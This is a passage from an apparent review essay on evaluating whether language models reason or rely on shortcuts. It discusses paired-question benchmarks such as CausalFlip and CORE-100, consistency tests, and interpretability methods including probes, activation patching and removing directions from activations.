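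A model could still guess the answer from the form of the question, so half of the pairs reverse the pattern. For example, typing practice does increase typing speed during city budget week, and budget week causes neither the practice nor the increase in speed.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B in several ways and tested it on 1,000 questions for each of three causal structures. Guessing would score 50%.

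| Training | Common cause | Chain of causes | Common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Reasoning steps and answers | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| The same, with the steps gradually dropped | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

The paper interprets the low scores after answer-only training as a sign that the model matched similar wording. But this shortcut would have pushed accuracy towards zero, and accuracy hardly moved. Unless two opposite effects cancelled out, the model learned little from the answers.

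The reasoning steps clearly helped, but they may not have taught the model about causes. In the typing example, budget week has nothing to do with the other two events. A model could notice whether one event is unrelated to the others, combine that with the form of the question, and get both answers right. If most of the reversed pairs in CausalFlip contain an unrelated event, a model could use this shortcut to answer them.

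Wang and colleagues also tried an invariance test by adding the same irrelevant passage before the reasoning steps in training. Accuracy fell by an average of 16.1 points for the model trained on the full steps and 9.2 points for the model whose steps were gradually removed. Removing the steps evidently made the model less sensitive to extra text. But a long irrelevant passage can also make the steps harder to learn, so the larger fall doesn't show that the model trained on the full steps relied on similar wording.

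### Driving to the car wash

In February 2026, a question that chatbots often got wrong spread on social media: if the car wash is 50 metres away, should I walk or drive? The distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there to be washed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that "drive" can also be a shortcut. A model might give that answer because it accounts for the need to bring the car, or because it favours "drive" in any question of this kind. Asking whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card can distinguish the two, because that errand doesn't require the car.

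CORE-100 is a set of 100 such pairs of questions, with the two versions in each pair differing by only one or a few words. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the item light enough to carry. The set includes a pair only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the right action for each version. Each model answered every version seven times.

| | Right when the constraint applies | Right when it doesn't | Average |
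|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 88.3% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 83.3% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 81.6% | 90.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 69.4% | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 60.6% | 70.5% |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 90.2% | 93.3% |

All ten models in the study did worse when the constraint was absent. A test that included only questions with the constraint would overstate the average by

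½ × (error rate without the constraint − error rate with it).

For Claude Opus 4.6, this is ½ × (18.4 − 0) = 9.2 points. The model ranks first on the questions with the constraint but fourth on the average.

The human raters also made more errors without the constraint (9.8%) than with it (3.5%), though their gap was smaller than the models'. The versions without the constraint may therefore be slightly less clear-cut, so a preference for caution may not explain all of the models' gap. The raters' scores also somewhat overstate their accuracy, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the items.

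The models also still fail on the original kind of question, where something has to be physically present, like the car at the car wash. They chose the right action on these questions 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of constraint. GPT-5.4 chose it only 47% of the time. These results date from July 2026, and newer models may do better.

Li and colleagues looked more closely at seven open models by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They measured the preference for walking as s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive), for a trip to the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. In every model the two curves had a similar shape, with

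s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ,

where δ was between −2.0 and −10.1. Needing the car made driving more attractive by a roughly fixed amount, but six models still preferred to walk to the car wash at 100 metres.

GPT-OSS-120B correctly chose to drive, but it only slightly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small influence was enough to make it choose driving. Li and colleagues argue that a model that had grasped the constraint would show the same preference at every distance. I think that standard is too strict, since a longer distance is another reason to drive. The weak preference for walking to the coffee shop is better evidence that the constraint had little to do with the model's right answer.

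Li and colleagues tried three instructions to think more carefully on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction produced a statistically significant improvement in telling the two versions of a question apart. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions for reaching the goal hardly changed its accuracy on questions with the constraint, and it applied absent constraints 4.9 points more often.

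A language model that grades the answers can introduce the same error. When GPT-5.4 was given a description of the constraint that each pair was about, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong on the versions without that constraint. It graded all of them correctly when it was given only the question, the correct answer and the response.

### Arithmetic methods used in the wrong place

Some quick methods are valid for certain problems. To compute 98 × 34, we can subtract 2 × 34 from 100 × 34 and get 3,332. In *SenseMath*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call these methods shortcuts and study whether models can identify when to use them. They pair each problem with a control version that is supposed to have no shortcut, such as 47 × 40.

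Five models were asked whether each problem could be solved much faster with mental arithmetic or a clever observation. GPT-4o mini answered "yes" every time. The other four correctly answered "no" on between 0% and 21% of the control problems. Overall accuracy ranged from 61% to 66%, and always answering "yes" would have scored 66%.

This looks like a strong standing preference, although some of the "yes" answers are reasonable. For example, we can compute 47 × 40 by multiplying 47 by 4 and adding a zero. Another control problem is 33 × 87, with the options 3031, 2973, 3187 and 2871. Zhuang and colleagues say that none can be eliminated, but the product must end in 1, which rules out 2973 and 3187.

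When Zhuang and colleagues asked for intuition and estimation instead of step-by-step working, Qwen3 8B's accuracy stayed the same on problems with a good quick method and fell by 8 to 10 points on the others. We would expect this if the model used quick methods where they don't work. GPT-4.1 mini gained about 9 points on both the suitable problems and the control problems. Better use of quick methods can't easily explain the gain on the controls. One possible reason is that long step-by-step working could exceed the limit of 512 tokens per answer.

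### Current models on easy questions

The newest models make far fewer mistakes on simple questions, but they are not fully consistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in 136 families of one original and three close variants. A variant might rename things or change the layout of a picture. The method for solving it stays the same, though the answer may change.

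Each model answered every question six times. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. Kelly and colleagues also calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all. That chance averaged 86% for the same five models, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2 got 93.4% of single answers right and had a 73.7% chance of getting all 16 right.

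If *cⱼ* is the number of correct answers out of six to question *j*, the score for a family is

C(c₁, 4)/C(6, 4) × C(c₂, 4)/C(6, 4) × C(c₃, 4)/C(6, 4) × C(c₄, 4)/C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from *n*. Suppose a model gets 23 of its 24 answers in a family right. The question with the error contributes 5/15, so a single mistake lowers the family's score from 1 to one third.

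A fall from about 97% to 86% is therefore smaller than it might seem. If errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The top models do better because their errors cluster on particular questions. Different models also tend to fail the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while there were few errors on the other three questions.

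Shortcuts seem to explain only a small part of the inconsistency. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to classify the errors, and it attributed 73% of wrong answers to misreading an image. It classified 8% as cases where the tested model had accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed. About 9% of all answers were wrong, so these cases make up less than 1% of answers. The rate on altered riddles alone could be much higher, because most questions were of other kinds.

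The set also overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. Individual human raters got 90.8% of the original questions right, and nobody measured how consistent they were across the variants.

### When the rewritten question is simply harder

A model can fail a rewritten question because the rewriting made it harder, as Joshi and colleagues pointed out for HANS. A good control is a second edit of similar size that doesn't set the shortcut against the rule. Suppose a model gets 90% of our parking questions right, 60% after we change "raises" to "cuts", and 85% after an equally small but harmless change. The reversal then accounts for

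(90 − 60) − (90 − 85) = 25 points,

and the remaining 5 points come from editing the text at all. The placebo examples in the economics test served the same purpose.

For this control, Li and colleagues added an irrelevant clause, such as one about the colour of the couch's cover, to the questions with a constraint. This changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points. A matching clause that stated the constraint, such as the couch being too heavy to carry, raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points more than the irrelevant one did. The model could evidently use the constraint when the prompt stated it, so many of its errors came from failing to identify the constraint when it was unstated.

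In Kelly and colleagues' study, the 12 best models' chance of giving four correct answers in a row differed by at most 4.5 points between the original and rewritten questions, so rewriting did not make the questions much harder on average.

A harmless edit can't control for everything, because the reversed question may require knowledge or calculations that the original didn't. Researchers can address this by counting only cases in which the model has shown it can do the work. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) pairs impossible problems with solvable twins, and one of its comparisons between two models includes only pairs in which both models solved the solvable twin. If a model then reports a solution to the impossible version, a general inability to do the engineering is less likely to be the reason. Excluding pairs shrinks the sample, which in this case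 had only 21 pairs to begin with.

Random variation can also look like a failed test. In the same study, GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of 25 solvable problems in all three runs, while GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 every time. If a model's answers to an unchanged question vary that much, a different answer to a reworded version is weak evidence that the model relies on a shortcut. Researchers therefore need to ask both the original and the rewritten question more than once.

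## What a model's internal activity adds to its answers

Rewriting a question shows whether a model's answer changes when it should, but not whether a model that answers wrongly lacks the necessary information or has it and doesn't use it. To tell these apart, researchers look at what the network computes between the prompt and the answer. A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which each of its layers (successive stages of calculation) updates. Outside researchers can read or change activations only in open models.

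### Probes, patches and directions

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts something from activations. In the parking example, we could record activations while a model reads many questions, then train a probe to predict whether the town raised or cut its fee. If the probe works on new questions, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it.

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a model into another. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses the prompt "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and a second that replaces "linguist" with "actor". If we copy an activation from the first run into the second and the model now outputs "linguist", that activation was enough to change the answer. In early layers the patch works at the word "linguist", and in late layers it works at the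 last word of the prompt.

A patching score measures how much of the difference between two runs a patch restores:

R = (patched − original) / (target − original).

Suppose a town cuts its parking fee, but a misleading example leads the model to answer "fall" instead of "rise". The log-odds of "rise" against "fall" are −2 with the misleading example and +2 with neutral text. Copying some activations from the neutral run into the misleading one raises the log-odds to +1. This patch scores (1 + 2)/(2 + 2) = 0.75, where 0 means it changed nothing and 1 means it fully restored the behaviour. The result depends on the prompts and the measure, so *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) treats a patch as evidence about one setup, not a full account of how the model works.

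Researchers can also remove a *direction*. If we treat an activation as a point *h* in space, and *d* is a direction of length 1, the edit is

h → h − α(h · d)d,

where α is the dose. With h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), a dose of 1 gives (0, 4) and a dose of 2 gives (−3, 4). If the answer changes, and removing random directions has no such effect, the model was relying on that direction. If the answer stays the same, the model may have the same information elsewhere.

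### Patching the Simpson's-paradox models

Xun applied patching to the small models that reversed the sign of an effect when the prompt contained observational records. The replacement activations came from a run in which those records were all zeros. A score of 1 means the slope of the model's predictions fully recovered.

| Activations replaced | Score |
|---|---|
| Observational records, layers 1–4 of 8 | 1.01 to 1.04 |
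| Observational records, layers 5–7 | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| Observational records, layer 8 | 0.00 |
| Everything else in the prompt, layers 1–4 | at most 0.21 |
| Eight selected components | 0.20 |

A second model, trained from a different random start, gave similar results for the records.

The high scores in the earliest layers are expected, because replacing all the activations for the records at that stage is almost the same as replacing the records in the prompt, which Xun had already tried. The zero in the last layer probably also follows from the design of the network, because no later layer reads those positions. The scores for layers 5 to 7 are more informative, because they suggest that the records can still mislead the model very late, when it computes the answer.

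Xun also looked for a small set of components responsible for the effect. The eight that looked best on one group of worlds scored 0.20 on another, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.43 to 0.67. They were not reliably better than random components, though the test covered only eight worlds.

The effect may be spread across the network, or the search may have missed components that work together. If either of two components can suppress the right answer, patching only one has no effect, but patching both restores the answer. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) measured such interactions in three language models. In 171 of 185 runs, patching both sites together made the interaction more than ten times as visible as patching them separately. Xun claims only that replacing the records' activations is sufficient to restore the answer, and these results support no stronger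 claim.

### Sign errors in mathematics

A model can also write a minus where a plus belongs in a calculation. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) describe a problem on which Qwen-2.5-72B answered 323 instead of 83 because of one such sign error in otherwise correct arithmetic.

Researchers collected sign errors and correct solutions from five open models on two tasks, determinants of 4 × 4 matrices and integration by parts. They replayed each solution up to the sign and decoded every layer's activation with the model's output step, a method called the *logit lens*. The preference for the written sign peaked in the last quarter of the network in 70% to 100% of the errors with a clear reading, depending on the model and task. Correct signs mostly showed the same pattern.

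The next step was to remove the direction that separates "−" from "+" in the model's output. Removing it at one late layer of Llama-3.3-70B, with a dose of 2, corrected 32 of 204 wrong signs on determinants. The same edit at a control layer flipped at most two, and removing a random direction flipped none. In Qwen-2.5-72B, the edit corrected at most one of 143 wrong signs at either of the layers that seemed to write the sign.

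The direction may still matter in Qwen despite this result, because several layers write the sign and the others can compensate when researchers edit only one. Agarwal and colleagues had more success when they edited two layers at a dose of 3. The table gives the number of signs this changed on determinants.

| | Minus signs at errors | Correct minus signs | Correct plus signs |
|---|---|---|---|
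| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 of 121 | 131 of 138 | 0 of 72 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 11 of 39 | 66 of 159 | 0 of 29 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33 of 84 | 74 of 126 | 6 of 62 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 62 of 185 | 92 of 147 | 42 of 53 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6 of 173 | 2 of 176 | 1 of 23 |

(Agarwal and colleagues count nine of Llama's 42 changes and ten of Mistral's 62 as harmful.)

The edit is not a usable correction, because the direction represents "minus" whether or not the minus sign is a mistake. Suppose Llama writes 100 minus signs and 10 are wrong. At the rates in the table, the edit would correct about three of the wrong signs and break about 85 of the 90 correct ones. To use it safely, we would already have to know which signs were wrong.

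Patching also corrected almost nothing. Agarwal and colleagues copied the average activation from correct solutions into wrong ones, but at the layers that write the sign, the two sets of activations were too similar for this to make much difference. These layers seem to write whichever sign the model is going to use, so knowing where they are does not explain why the sign is wrong.

Phi-4 is the clearest example of the gap between finding an error and correcting it. On determinants, 97% of its clear errors peaked late, the highest share of the five models, but the edit changed almost none of them. About 15 layers contribute to the sign, and the written sign leads by a median of 17.8 logits, or odds of about 54 million to 1. Before scoring the new cases, Agarwal and colleagues predicted that the edit would have little effect on Phi-4.

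The measurements showed that two late layers in Qwen favour "minus" even when the model writes a plus, and that another layer partly offsets them. Counting errors would miss this bias, because Qwen's determinant errors are almost evenly split, with 102 wrong minuses and 104 wrong pluses. One of the two layers already favoured "minus" before instruction tuning. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from mathematical writing, which marks negative numbers but usually leaves positive ones unmarked.

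### Information that the answers don't express

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested whether models have information about cause and effect that their yes/no answers don't show. They used CLadder questions whose facts contradict common sense, such as a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a probe on questions that agree with common sense and tested it on 80 that contradict it. Across nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe found the right answer at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' yes/no answers were right 35.0% to 52.5% of the time.

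Two of the models answered "yes" every time, and Mistral 7B did so 95% of the time. A standing preference for "yes" explains these three models' wrong answers better than a return to common sense, which is how Ding and Zhang describe them. A model that always followed common sense would score close to zero on these questions, not 50%.

The probe's accuracy may also be misleading. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the answer was partly tied to the format of the question, so the probe could have learned the format. When they trained a probe on one wording and tested it on others, its average accuracy was 67.2%. They also wrote stricter questions to separate direct causes from common causes and correlations. On these, the probe for Qwen2.5 14B was always right, but so were the model's yes/no answers. This result supports the probe but does not reproduce the gap between its accuracy and that of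 the model's answers.

To find out whether the models use this information, Ding and Zhang removed the direction from a late layer of Qwen2.5 7B. The difference between the model's responses to a question and to its causally reversed version fell by 96%, whereas removing a random direction left it almost unchanged. So the model seems to use the direction, but changing only the activation's value along it moved yes/no accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

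Replacing the whole activation had a larger effect. Ding and Zhang took 42 questions that the model had got wrong and copied in activations from matching questions that agreed with common sense. The model then got 24 right. Each question had only two possible answers, so any change of answer corrected the error, and a patch this late may just copy over the matching question's answer. The result doesn't show that the model's own activations contained the right answer.

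The best evidence that Qwen2.5 7B had the information came from changing the answer format. The model scored 26.3% when asked a plain yes/no question about the cause and 98.8% when asked to choose between "A causes B" and "B causes A". The choice may be an easier task, since the model only has to identify the direction given in the story. Still, the yes/no score alone would have greatly understated what the model could do.

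A low score on a test that uses only a model's answers can therefore reflect a problem with the answer format rather than a lack of knowledge. Asking the same question in several formats is a simple way to check for this, and it also works on closed models. Probe results can suggest when the check is worthwhile, but the probe's accuracy should not replace the model's score, because users receive the model's answers and not the probe's.

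The study also shows that the logit lens, which decodes intermediate activations with the model's own output step, can miss information those activations contain. On the same questions, the lens was only 50.0% to 58.3% accurate, while the probe was nearly perfect. This weakens Agarwal and colleagues' argument that sign errors begin late, which is based on the lens showing no clear preference in the middle layers. The choice of sign could already be present there in a form the lens doesn't detect.

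### The same accuracy with different rules

Even a reliable finding about one model may not apply to another trained on the same data. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on artificial documents with conflicting facts. A comparable document might give a parking fee as £2 several times, then as £3 once, and end with a question about the current fee.

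The old value always appeared several times and the new one only once. A model could therefore always be right by picking either the latest value or the rarest. Liao and Liang trained three models from different random starts on each of 25 versions of the data, and all 75 reached at least 99.9% accuracy.

To separate the two rules, the researchers edited the documents so that the old value appeared once and the new value several times. The latest value, and therefore the right answer, stayed the same. If a model favours rare values, the edit should make the old value more likely. On one version of the data, the old value became more likely in 98% of documents for one model, 48% for another and 10% for the third. The three models differed by more than 30 percentage points on 13 of the 25 versions.

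Liao and Liang measured output probabilities, but the lesson also applies to studies of activations. The two extreme models, studied separately, would each have given a statistically overwhelming result, in opposite directions. The training data did not favor one rule over the other, so chance and the details of training determined which tendency appeared. A study of a single model therefore supports conclusions only about that model, and claims about the effect of the training data require several training runs.

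The timing of learning was more consistent. Many models first copied the value at a fixed distance from the end of the document, a shortcut that works a third of the time if there are three equally likely distances. They abandoned it sooner when the old value appeared more often. On average, they took about 4,200 to 6,100 training steps to abandon it with three repetitions and about 400 with 12.

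Testing too early could also reverse the conclusion. Of the 75 models, 32 strongly favoured the repeated value before they learned to look up the right fact. In another case, a model favoured the rare value in 34% of documents at step 10,000 and in 86% at step 12,000, while its accuracy stayed at 100%.

### When internal evidence changes the verdict

Internal evidence changes the conclusion of a behavioural test when it rules out an explanation that fits the model's answers. If a model fails a question, finding the relevant information in its activations with a probe is not enough, because the model may be unable to use that information. Patching the activations is more convincing if it corrects the answer where the rule being tested applies and doesn't change other answers.

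*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) sets such a standard for questions with an unstated constraint, such as the need to have the car at the car wash. A patch taken from a prompt that states the constraint must raise the log-odds of the right answer over the shortcut answer by more than 1 when the constraint applies, and change them by no more than 1 when the constraint doesn't apply. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The edit to Llama's minus signs would fail such a test because it broke almost all the correct ones.

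If editing the prompt has already shown what causes an effect, internal evidence only describes how the effect arises. Xun deleted the observational records from the prompt and found that they had caused the reversals, and patching then showed where in the network they had their effect. The same would apply to sign copying in economics, where the test with false signs has already shown that the sign of the earlier finding affects the answer. Tracing that influence through the layers would not tell us whether a model gives the finding too much weight.

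Internal methods are better suited to testing for memory, because no edit to the prompt can delete what a model remembers. Memory remains a possible reason Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted misleading signs in economics. With an open model that resisted them equally well, researchers could try to remove the stored result of a study and check that the model's other economic knowledge was intact. If the model still predicted the right sign when the example was misleading, memory would be much less likely to explain its success.
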